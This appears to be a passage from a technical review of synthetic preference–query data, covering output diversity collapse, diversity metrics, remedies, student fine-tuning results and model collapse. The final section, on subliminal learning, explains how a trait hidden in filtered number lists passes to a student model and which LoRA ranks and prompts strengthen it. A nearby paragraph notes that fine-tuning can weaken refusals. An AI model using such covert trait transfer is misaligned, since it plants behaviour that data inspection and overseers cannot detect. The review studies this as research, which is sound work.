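The generator doesn't change between calls, so its output should be as varied on the last call as on the first, although Lingo and Chhajer describe the problem as a progressive loss of diversity. Repetition increases because each new item has more earlier items it can repeat. A developer who looks over the first 20 pairs may therefore see no problem, even if a set of 1,000 would be full of near-copies.

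Models also repeat themselves on requests from real users. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries, based on real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a query had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This isn't a fair baseline, because even different people's answers to the same query share a subject.

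Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two visible groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

### Where the skew comes from

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning with a method such as DPO, then reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how much of the skew comes from post-training and how much was already in the base model.

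In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that post-training makes repetition worse. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 on 78% of calls. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A on all 200 calls.

Raising the temperature could not have fixed the problem here. Developers often do this to get more variety, because a higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the words a model might pick next. But on some of the tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two answers differed by more than 14. Turning a gap of that size into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

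The researchers then compared three base models with their post-trained versions. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The base models averaged about 0.20, and the post-trained versions 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Additional pretraining did not raise the error in a Qwen model, which scored 0.17 after continued pretraining on code, slightly better than its base. The base models weren't reliable either, as each failed on two of the five tasks.

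How much each training stage narrows the output depends on its data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning version, which learned from the outputs of two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and little afterwards. The instruction version, which learned from a wider range of sources, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points in DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity.

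Some of this loss is desirable, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models were more varied than the data they were supposed to match, and that fine-tuning could bring models closer to the data whether they started with too much variety or too little.

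#### Annotators' taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the repetition to the people who compare answers for preference tuning. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may choose the more typical of two equally good answers.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. Within these pairs, people gave higher helpfulness ratings to answers to which a base model assigned higher probability. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This supports the hypothesis, but typically worded answers may also be more helpful for other reasons, such as clarity, that correctness ratings don't capture.

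Even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If several answers are equally useful, the optimum of preference tuning is

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\,|\,x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where π_ref is the base model and β, as in DPO, controls how closely the trained model stays to it. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1. With an exponent of 2, an answer that was four times as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. In the example with 1,020 preferences, the same exponent would reduce the expected number of different preferences in 500 calls from 115 to about 21, which is the 20 common ones and almost nothing else.

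But the researchers' own results suggest that annotators' comparisons aren't the main cause. They measured the diversity of poems written by Tulu 3, an open model, at each stage of post-training. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after DPO. The larger drop came before the model had trained on any comparisons.

#### Habits learned in pretraining

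In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that models learn their favourite answers in pretraining and that post-training mostly brings them out. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which covered the five topics they later tested. The model still favoured one comparison for each of four topics, and none of those comparisons appeared in the 30 metaphors.

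They then added one metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already tended to make, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of the metaphors the model then generated. When it compared the topic to a food, such as time to a sandwich, the model didn't start using the comparison. For time, it took five to seven copies of the food metaphor before the model began to use it.

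Finally, the researchers tested base models without any fine-tuning. The models gave varied results when simply asked to complete "time is". When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's reply might, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, and 85% of OLMo's compared it to a thief.

This is good evidence that the favourites exist before post-training, but it comes from fairly small models and from metaphors on only five topics. Recent base models may also have learned to imitate assistants from text that assistants wrote, a possibility Fortier and colleagues raise for Qwen3.

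The explanations are compatible. In the formula above, π_ref determines which answers the trained model favours, and γ determines how strongly it favours them. Switching to a base model might not solve the problem for preference–query pairs, because a base model can't follow instructions reliably and would need examples in the prompt. In the metaphor experiment, adding three well-known examples was enough to make base models converge.

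Training a base model with reinforcement learning alone is another option. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 versions trained this way and found that they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. However, their stories beat the base model's only about half the time, while those from the fully post-trained versions did so over 97% of the time.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measures of variety, such as ROUGE-L and distinct-n, compare wording. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word phrases in a set divided by the total number of n-word phrases. Both measures take little compute, but a set that repeats the same idea in new words can still score as varied.

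Post-trained models are good at varying their wording. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning version, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only the wording would have missed that the stories had become more similar by the embedding measure.

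Embedding distance catches most paraphrases, but it can make different preferences look like duplicates. "I love spicy food" and "I can't stand spicy food" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even though an assistant should act on them in opposite ways. The average distance can also hide repetition within a set. If half the preferences are about peanuts and half are about hotels, the average may look acceptable even though the set contains only two ideas.

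Counting clusters deals with that case. A clustering program groups items whose embeddings lie close together, and the number of groups serves as a rough count of ideas. This number depends on the minimum group size the program accepts, and it can fall as a set grows, because new items may fill the gap between two groups and merge them. Collapse rate, which Lingo and Chhajer used for the exam questions, instead measures how many late items nearly duplicate early ones. It doesn't count late items that repeat one another or items from the middle of the run.

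Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, introduced DCScore, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set of n:

$$\text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(K_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(K_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here K_ij is the similarity between items i and j. Each term is the probability that a classifier with one category per item would assign item i to its own category. An item unlike all the others contributes nearly 1, while two identical items contribute about half each. The score therefore runs from 1, when all items are the same, to n, when all are different.

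The setting τ controls how sharply the score separates similar items. Suppose a set has two copies of a peanut allergy and one dislike of historic hotels, with a similarity of 1 between the copies and 0 between the allergy and the dislike. With τ at 0.1, the score is 2.0, which matches the number of distinct preferences. With τ at 1, it is only 1.4. Scores are comparable only if they use the same τ and embedding model.

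To test the measure, Zhu and colleagues generated text at different temperatures and checked whether the score rose with the temperature. The rank correlation was between 0.978 and 0.997, but distinct-n was almost as high, at 0.970 to 0.994. Temperature affects the choice of words, so this test can't show whether a measure detects repeated ideas. The correlation with rankings by three people was lower, at 0.79 to 0.90.

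A high score also doesn't make a dataset useful. In the same study, a set generated without examples at a low temperature had a DCScore of 482, and a text classifier trained on it reached 89% accuracy. A set generated with examples scored 1,376, but a classifier trained on it reached only 70%.

Variety needs to be measured separately for preferences and queries. A thousand different preferences may all be paired with a request for restaurants in Rome, and a single measurement on the combined text could miss this repetition. Developers may also want to repeat a preference on purpose, for example to pair an allergy with some queries it applies to and others it doesn't.

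### Removing duplicates and keeping a memory

Deduplication is the most direct remedy. The developer computes an embedding for each new item and rejects the item if its similarity to any accepted item is above a threshold. Lingo and Chhajer tried several thresholds on 1,000 packaging ideas. A threshold of 0.80 left 869 ideas, 0.85 left 950, and 0.95 left 999.

However, deduplication can't add new preferences. In the earlier example, it would reduce 500 preferences to 115, and the developer would still lack most of the rare ones.

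Deduplication can also remove too much. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), a study of simulated survey respondents, points out that some duplicates are realistic, because some combinations of traits are common in the population. Many users are vegetarian, for example. A test set may need only a few of them, but a training set meant to resemble real users should contain more.

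Lingo and Chhajer's full method, Dynamic Context Evolution, adds a memory that shapes the next prompt. It works as follows:

1. A program builds a new prompt before each call. It includes the ten most recent ideas, five ideas from the most crowded areas of the embedding space, and the number of ideas in each category so far.
2. The program adds one of four strategies in rotation. These tell the generator to fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, or work under an extreme constraint.
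3. The generator writes five ideas and estimates how likely another model would be to produce each one.
4. The program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more, then discards near-duplicates and stores the rest.

For preferences, the prompt might report that the set has 47 items on diet and two on pets, and ask for more on pets.

The researchers compared versions of the method on packaging ideas, over 200 calls. In the table, "diversity retained" compares the last batch's score with the first's. The score is how unlikely the generator rated an idea, multiplied by the idea's distance from its nearest neighbour in memory. The first two measures are averages for methods with several runs, but the cluster counts all come from one run.

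| Method | Runs | Collapse rate | Diversity retained | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 3 | 5.6% | 20.4% | 2 |
| Self-rated filter | 2 | 3.2% | 22.4% | 14 |
| Filter and deduplication | 3 | 0.0% | 22.1% | 2 |
| Deduplication | 1 | 0.0% | 26.1% | 9 |
| Adaptive prompts | 1 | 2.8% | 24.7% | 17 |
| Adaptive prompts and deduplication | 1 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 19 |
| Full method | 3 | 0.0% | 23.6% | 18 |

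The collapse rates of zero are weak evidence of variety because deduplication nearly guaranteed them. It rejected any idea with a similarity above 0.85 to an earlier one, and the collapse rate counts late ideas with a similarity above 0.85 to early ones. When the researchers recalculated the rate with a different embedding model, the full method still scored zero, but plain prompting scored only 0.8%, so there was little repetition to reduce in this task.

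The cluster counts are more informative, and they favour adaptive prompts. But plain prompting's count of 2 was unusually low. Its other two runs produced 14 and 17 clusters, while the full method produced 17 or 18 every time. The advantage also reverses when clusters can be as small as three ideas, with plain prompting averaging 33 clusters and the full method 20. The researchers suggest that this setting splits repetitive output into many small groups.

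Plain prompting also scored well on diversity retained. With the second embedding model, it kept 32.7% in one run, compared with 28.7% for the full method. With the original embedding model, the full method's advantage across three runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.50).

The self-rated filter appears to contribute very little. With both the filter and deduplication in use, 943 of 1,000 ideas survived, and deduplication accounts for all 57 rejections. Under plain prompting, the generator gave 852 of 1,000 ideas an estimate of 10% or more, but when the prompt asked for ideas below 10%, it evidently rated nearly all of them below 10%. Its estimates were also almost unrelated to how typical an idea was, with a correlation of −0.065 between the estimate and the idea's distance from the centre of the set.

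The share of items rejected as duplicates is better evidence for adaptive prompts. When the researchers added these prompts, that share fell from 15.5% to 8.1% for exam questions, and from 30.1% to 11.0% for packaging ideas written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. These are again single runs, but the differences are large, and fewer rejections mean fewer wasted calls. The full method cost about $0.50 per 1,000 ideas.

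Lingo and Chhajer also trained classifiers to predict each idea's category. They tested the classifiers on held-out items from the same generated set, which favours repetitive data because near-copies of the training items end up in the test. For exam questions, the classifier scored 84% on data from plain prompting and 13% on data from the full method. The full method was also at a disadvantage because its training set was much smaller.

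With the prompts that target gaps, the generator named the categories itself and produced 707 labels for 950 ideas, so nearly every category looked empty. A developer of preference–query pairs can avoid this problem with a fixed list of topics and subtopics like PrefEval's. Some of the other strategies suit ideas for packaging better than user preferences. Reversing assumptions or imposing extreme constraints could fill a dataset with preferences that hardly anyone has.

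### Asking for many answers in one call

Models that repeat themselves across calls can often produce a varied distribution within a single call. In experiments on post-training by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, but 0.03 when it either listed many answers in one call or gave the probability of each answer. Asking it to reason step by step or follow a sampling algorithm barely helped, because any random numbers it generated in the process were also skewed.

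The gap also appears with opinions and tastes. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real respondents. The error was 0.46 when the model answered as 100 different personas and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers in one call. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking repeatedly for one preferred travel destination gave almost no variety, while a single request for a distribution returned 34 or 35 destinations. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares how people and models think, one distribution stated by Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the spread of human answers better than ten separate runs did. The median divergence on text tasks was 0.11 for the distribution and 0.29 for the runs.

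Zhang and colleagues turned this into a general prompting method, verbalized sampling. The developer asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. The prompt can also ask for answers from the tails of the distribution, such as those with a probability below 10% each. They argue that this works because the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most familiar joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

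In creative writing, the method produced text whose embeddings were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, and larger models gained more. Small models trained on 1,000 maths questions generated with the method averaged 36.1% on three maths tests, compared with 34.3% when the questions came from plain lists and 30.6% when they were requested one at a time.

Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. People rated how different two jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes from a plain list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting probabilities had no consistent advantage over just asking for all the answers to a question.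 With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them, while a small Llama model's was 92.4% and 93.8%.

Long lists can also lower quality. Zhang and colleagues noticed this when they asked for too many items per call, and they used five for most tasks.

One way to avoid this is to separate choosing a preference from writing the pair. The developer could ask once for 40 kinds of preference about hotels, have a program pick one at random, and have the generator write a pair for it in a new call. The program can draw evenly from the list, which the generator can't do by itself. The pairs can only be as varied as the list, so the developer would still need different lists for different subtopics.

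The same idea works for wording. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, found that a model rewriting requests one at a time kept using the same opening. The remedy was to request six versions per call, each with a different framing from a menu, and keep the valid version whose opening words had appeared least often so far. This method would also suit the queries in preference–query pairs.

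### Several generators and real text

The overlap that Jiang and colleagues found between models limits how much variety a developer can gain by using several generators. If the 500 calls in the earlier example are split between two generators with the same 20 common preferences but entirely different rare ones, the expected number of different preferences rises only from 115 to about 118. Even if the common preferences also differ, it reaches only about 138, because 80% of each generator's calls still produce one of its own 20 common preferences.

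Repeated runs of one model have the same limitation. Lingo and Chhajer pooled three runs of plain prompting, about 3,000 ideas in all, and removed the duplicates. By their measure, the pooled set retained 21.6% of its diversity, slightly less than the 23.6% that the full method averaged with a third as many ideas.

Changing the sampling method helps only a little. Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment with min-p decoding, which adjusts the choice of words according to the model's confidence and allows much higher temperatures. Fewer answers were nearly identical, but 61% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

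Changing the prompt between calls changes the distribution the generator samples from. Even superficial changes have some effect. Jang and colleagues reduced the error by 21% when GPT-4o answered surveys as different personas by shuffling the order of the options and rewording the questions. Varying the seed examples and attributes from call to call changes the distribution more.

Real text can supply this variation. If a developer starts with real questions and has the generator write preferences to go with them, much as Lee and colleagues did with existing instructions, the queries will be as varied as the questions people ask. The preferences might still be repetitive, since the generator could pair every restaurant question with an allergy, so the developer would need to track which preferences the generator had used.

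## What models learn from training on generated pairs

A preference–query pair contains no answer, so a developer has to add one before training a student model on it. What the student learns depends partly on who writes the answer and what the prompt contains when the answer is written.

### Turning a pair into a training example

A stronger model can write the answers, as GPT-4 Turbo did for the Multifaceted Collection, but the student can also write its own. For an experiment on PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues made their training examples in three steps:

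1. They gave Mistral-7B an explicit preference and its query, with nothing in between, and added the reminder to respect the preference.
2. They kept the model's answer as the target but left the reminder out of the training prompt.
3. They inserted 0, 5 or 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the query, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B to produce the target.

A model can learn from its own answers in this way because it wrote them under easier conditions. It gave each answer in a short conversation that included the reminder, and the training example pairs that answer with a longer conversation that has no reminder. With ten unrelated turns in the conversation, the original Mistral-7B followed 90% of explicit preferences with the reminder and 17% without it. With 70 turns, it followed 46% even with the reminder.

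The position of the preference may also matter. PrefEval conversations normally open with the preference, followed by the unrelated turns. In a separate test with 100 turns, two Claude 3 models followed preferences less often when the preferences appeared near the middle than near the beginning or end. A student trained only on conversations with the preference in the first message may learn to rely on that position, so a developer would do well to put some unrelated turns before the preference too.

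Preference tuning also needs a worse answer to pair with each better one. The simplest choice is the answer the model gives without the reminder, much as C3PO paired revised answers with the originals. But the student can learn any regular difference between the two. If the better answers are usually longer, or always open by mentioning the user's allergy, the student may learn those patterns along with the caution about peanuts.

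### Fine-tuning on PrefEval

Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 16 of PrefEval's 20 topics and tested it on the other four, without a reminder. It did better than the original model with retrieval, previously the best method. With retrieval, the original model had scored 91% at ten turns and 73% at 70, averaged over all 20 topics.

The benefit extended to conversations longer than any in the training data. At 70 turns, the model trained with ten inserted turns did much better than the models trained with fewer. In 100 test examples, the fine-tuned model also paid up to 5% more attention to the words of the preference when writing its answer. This is consistent with it having learned to look for preferences, but doesn't prove what caused the better answers.

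The training data contained only explicit preferences, so the researchers also tested the model on implicit ones. These tests included five unrelated turns. In the persona form, the user mentions the preference in passing, and in the choice form, the user reveals it by picking an option. The last column of the table comes from a different test, in which the original model had a reminder and ten unrelated turns.

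| Topic and form | Original model | After fine-tuning | Original model with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, persona | 1.8% | 55.4% | 54.7% |
| Restaurants, choice | 3.6% | 14.3% | 49.1% |
| Hotels, persona | 14.8% | 74.1% | 82.7% |
| Hotels, choice | 11.1% | 51.9% | 80.8% |

In the persona form, fine-tuning worked about as well as a reminder on restaurants and nearly as well on hotels. In the choice form it fell far short of the reminder, especially on restaurants, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 14.3%, or six more correct answers out of 56. The original model could often work out a preference from a choice when told to look for one. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it to act on preferences that users state, and to a lesser extent on those they only reveal through choices. Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly that the training strengthened the model's ability to infer preferences.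 The hotel results give this some support, but a developer who wants a student to learn from choices should probably include choices in the training data.

The held-out topics were new to the student, but Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the pairs for all 20 topics, and the same filters selected pairs whose preference and query clashed sharply. Some topics also overlap, since a user's gluten intolerance can come up under both restaurants and diet. The experiment therefore shows that the training carries over to new topics within one dataset. It doesn't show how the student would handle preferences in real users' words, or queries that the preference doesn't apply to, since PrefEval has no such queries.

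### Janus

Lee and colleagues trained on far more data, fine-tuning the Mistral 7B base model on the Multifaceted Collection's 197,000 system messages and answers to produce Janus. People compared Janus's answers with those of other models on a separate test set of 921 items, using a scoring guide written for each item. Janus's answer was better, or both answers were good, in 75% of comparisons with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, 72% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% with GPT-4. The paper's introduction gives somewhat different win rates (75%, 71% and 58%) and names GPT-4 Turbo rather than GPT-4 as the third model.

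GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers from 1 to 5. Janus averaged 4.17, compared with 3.93 for the instruction-tuned Mistral, 4.10 for GPT-4 and 4.39 for Llama 3 70B, which is ten times the size of Janus. These grades are weaker evidence than the human comparisons because GPT-4 Turbo wrote Janus's training answers. This could inflate Janus's scores through preference leakage, a judge's bias toward models trained on its own output.

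Lee and colleagues also varied the training data to find out what had helped:

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Score on the preference test | Score on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| One default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Written for specific preferences | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Specific preferences | Written for specific preferences | 4.17 | 7.74 |

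About half of the improvement came from the answers alone, when the student's prompt left out the preferences behind them. The other half came from adding the preferences to the prompt. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also rose.

When the researchers removed the system messages from the test, Janus's scores fell only slightly, although the grading still depended on those messages. A large part of its score must therefore reflect qualities that suit most users, such as thoroughness. Better evidence that Janus learned to follow preferences comes from its answers to the same instruction under three different system messages. Their average ROUGE-L similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo, which generated Janus's training data, so Janus changed its wording more than either of the other models did.

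Preference tuning with DPO on response pairs slightly improved a version of Janus fine-tuned on a third of the data, raising its score from 4.14 to 4.24.

### Response pairs that work in both directions

If the answer that accounts for a peanut allergy is always the better one, a student model can do well by becoming more careful about peanuts with everyone. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) prevents this by using each pair of answers twice, with the preference reversed the second time. Suppose one user can't eat spicy food, another loves it, and both ask where to have dinner in Chengdu. The generator writes one list of restaurants with mild food and another of restaurants with spicy food. The mild list is the better answer for the first user, and the spicy list is better for the second.

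DPO's loss shows why this works. Let m be the amount by which training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the mild list and the fiery list. If the student ignores the preference, m is the same for both users, and the average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta m) - \log\sigma(-\beta m)\big] \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

This average is never lower than the loss at the start of training. If βm is 1, for example, the loss falls to 0.31 for the user who avoids spice but rises to 1.31 for the other user, for an average of 0.81. The student can reduce the average below its starting value only if the preference changes which answer it favours. For an allergy, the opposite case could be a user with no allergy, for whom the generic list of restaurants is better.

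Gallego applied the method to writing styles. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, wrote texts meant to score low, moderately or extremely high on four rubrics, such as one that rewards unconventional, fragmented prose. They also summarised each rubric and target score as a short system prompt. This produced 900 training examples, far fewer than the Multifaceted Collection contains.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the students' texts from 0 to 100, and Gallego counted how often the score fell in the range that the system prompt called for. This share rose with training for all five models, from 60% to 83% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 68% to 77% for Phi-4-14B. But Phi-4 already put the three levels in nearly the right order before this training, and its rank correlation rose only from 0.92 to 0.93. It improved mostly by matching the cut-offs more closely (a text needed more than 92.5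 points to count as extremely high).

The tests used the same rubrics and system prompts as the training data. They show that a student can learn to switch between a few known styles from very little data, but not that it can follow a new preference. PrefEval's held-out topics and Janus's new system messages are stronger tests of this.

### What one generator costs the student

Besides making a student less accurate, a lack of variety in the training data can narrow what the student writes. Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of T tokens w₁, …, w_T, it is

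$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\,|\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared student models trained on one generator's answers with students trained on answers from four. They started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests with human-written answers, and had models write new answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the different versions. The table shows how predictable each student's answers to new requests were to the original Llama model.

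| Who wrote the training answers | Perplexity, 8B student | Perplexity, 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One generator (the student's own original model) | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four generators of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on one generator made the answers slightly more predictable than before, while training on four made them less predictable. The scores also varied less from answer to answer with one generator and more with four. Both differences are small compared with the effect of human answers.

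Perplexity on human text gave a similar result. Students trained on data from four generators predicted people's answers better than students trained on data from one, and better than the original models did. The students trained on one generator therefore seem to have missed some of the ways people write.

However, the students in the table differed in more than their number of generators. Those with one generator learned only from their own original model, while the others also learned from Qwen, Mistral or other models. When the 70B student learned from the 8B Llama alone, its perplexity rose to 1.27, as high as with four generators of its own size. Text from any unfamiliar source may therefore raise perplexity. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of variety from the other effects of mixing sources.

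Using several generators also gave more variety in wording than in ideas. The average semantic distance between answers was about 0.95 for every generator and only slightly larger for people, at 0.97. This fits the overlap between models' answers that Jiang and colleagues found. For preference–query pairs, using four models to write the answers might keep a student model from adopting one model's phrasing, but it wouldn't supply preferences that all four rarely write.

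### When varied data misses the target

Generated data can be more varied than real data and still be less useful for training a student model. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model to generate data at seven levels of diversity for each of two tasks. For questions about long documents, they lowered diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. For five-sentence stories, they changed the number of topics in the prompts. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on real data, which is lower when a model predicts the real answers better.

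In the main experiment, more diverse data generally led to a lower loss on both tasks, but students trained on real data always did better. For the document questions, this could be because even the most diverse generated set covered only a small part of the real set's range. That can't explain the story results, because the most diverse generated stories were more varied than the real ones.

Generated stories did worse than real ones as training data, which the researchers attribute to a shift in distribution. The generated stories differed from the real ones in length and in the kinds of text they contained. Their KL divergence from the real stories, which would be zero if the distributions were identical, was between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the generated questions. The shift may explain the worse results, but the most diverse generated stories still produced better students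 than less diverse ones did, even though they were the furthest from the real stories.

The effect of adding generated data to a small real set depended on the task. Adding generated questions to about 2,200 real document questions reduced the loss, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once generated questions made up about 80% of the data. That model also gained more from the less diverse sets. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones made the student models steadily worse, even though it made the data more diverse at first.

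Loss is a strict measure here because it penalises a student model for any difference in wording or length from the real text. A restaurant recommendation can be excellent even if a person would have phrased it differently. But generated preference–query pairs can also differ from real ones in ways that matter more. For example, a student trained only on pairs where the query clashes sharply with the preference, like PrefEval's, may learn to treat every request as a conflict.

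### Repeated training on a model's own output

Mistral-7B trained on its own answers for a single round. Problems can build up over several rounds if each new model trains on text from the one before. In an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues describe, only the first model trained on real data, and each later model trained entirely on its predecessor's output. The models got worse with each generation. The researchers called this model collapse and traced it to the loss of the rarest parts of the original data.

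The example from the previous section, with 20 common and 1,000 rare preferences, shows how rare items disappear. The first 500 calls were expected to produce about 115 different preferences. Suppose a student model learned exactly how often each one appeared in that set and generated 500 preferences of its own, then another student did the same with the new set, and so on. The expected number of different preferences would fall to about 81 in the second set, 66 in the third and 37 in the tenth. A preference missing from one set can't appear in any later set, and the common ones are unlikely to be missed. Real students can also write preferences that weren't in their training data, so they wouldn't lose variety in exactly this way.

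If every student also trained on the first set, none of its 115 preferences could drop out of the training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this argument in reply to Shumailov and colleagues, and found that models avoid collapse when developers keep the real data and add the generated data to it. Dohmatob and colleagues disagreed, concluding that models can collapse even if only 1% of their training data is generated.

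Part of this dispute may be about words, since Schaffelder and Gatt point out that researchers use "model collapse" in several senses. It also matters whether generated data replaces real data or adds to it. In another test, Zhu and colleagues kept the total amount of data the same and found that replacing just 10% of the real data with generated data raised the loss. But when they added generated questions to a small real set, the loss usually fell. Developers of preference–query pairs are mostly adding data, because they have few real pairs to replace. Zhu and colleagues also note that Meta used generated data in Llama 3's post-training, so it can be useful in practice.

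Training a model repeatedly on its own output may affect its wording sooner than its ideas. Schaffelder and Gatt cite an earlier study in which models trained this way lost variety in vocabulary and grammar, with less effect on meaning. A developer who reuses a student as the next generator should therefore keep the original seed examples and any real queries in the training data, and compare each new set with both the first set and the previous one.

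### What else students inherit

Students also pick up features of the training answers that nobody meant to teach, such as length. Janus wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo normally does, and they closely matched the length of the test's reference answers, which a model had helped write. Lee and colleagues attribute this to Janus's training. In Schaffelder and Gatt's data, the models' answers were about three times as long as people's, so a student trained on them would probably become wordier too.

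Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. Schaffelder and Gatt found this with both human and generated answers. Students trained on human answers tended to give poor answers to harmful requests, whereas those trained on generated answers remained fluent and were potentially more dangerous. Using more generators didn't reliably help. For the 70B student, four small generators seemed safer than one, but the share of dangerous answers rose as the four generators got larger. A language model graded the answers' harmfulness and quality, so the exact shares are uncertain.

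#### Subliminal learning

A developer can find long answers or stock phrases by reading the data, but some traits may pass to a student model through data that doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model, prompted to love cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any output that contains anything else. A student based on the same model then trains on the numbers without the cat prompt, and in some cases starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

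Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models to find out when this happens. They mostly used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are two narrow matrices, α is a scaling factor, and the rank r limits how complex the change to the weights can be. The original Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers to questions such as what its favourite animal is. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1% at rank 2, 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

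The effect also depended on the prompt. Training used Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. A rank-8 student trained and tested with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves 98% of the time. The learned change acted mainly at the words that training and testing had in common. Switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

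Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on traits. They found it for several animals but not for dolphins, and not at all in Llama 3.1. But their conclusion may not extend to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects in those models. LoRA is also common in practice, and Gallego, Schaffelder and Gatt, and Zhu and colleagues all used it to train their student models. Many developers also keep the same system prompt in training and in use.

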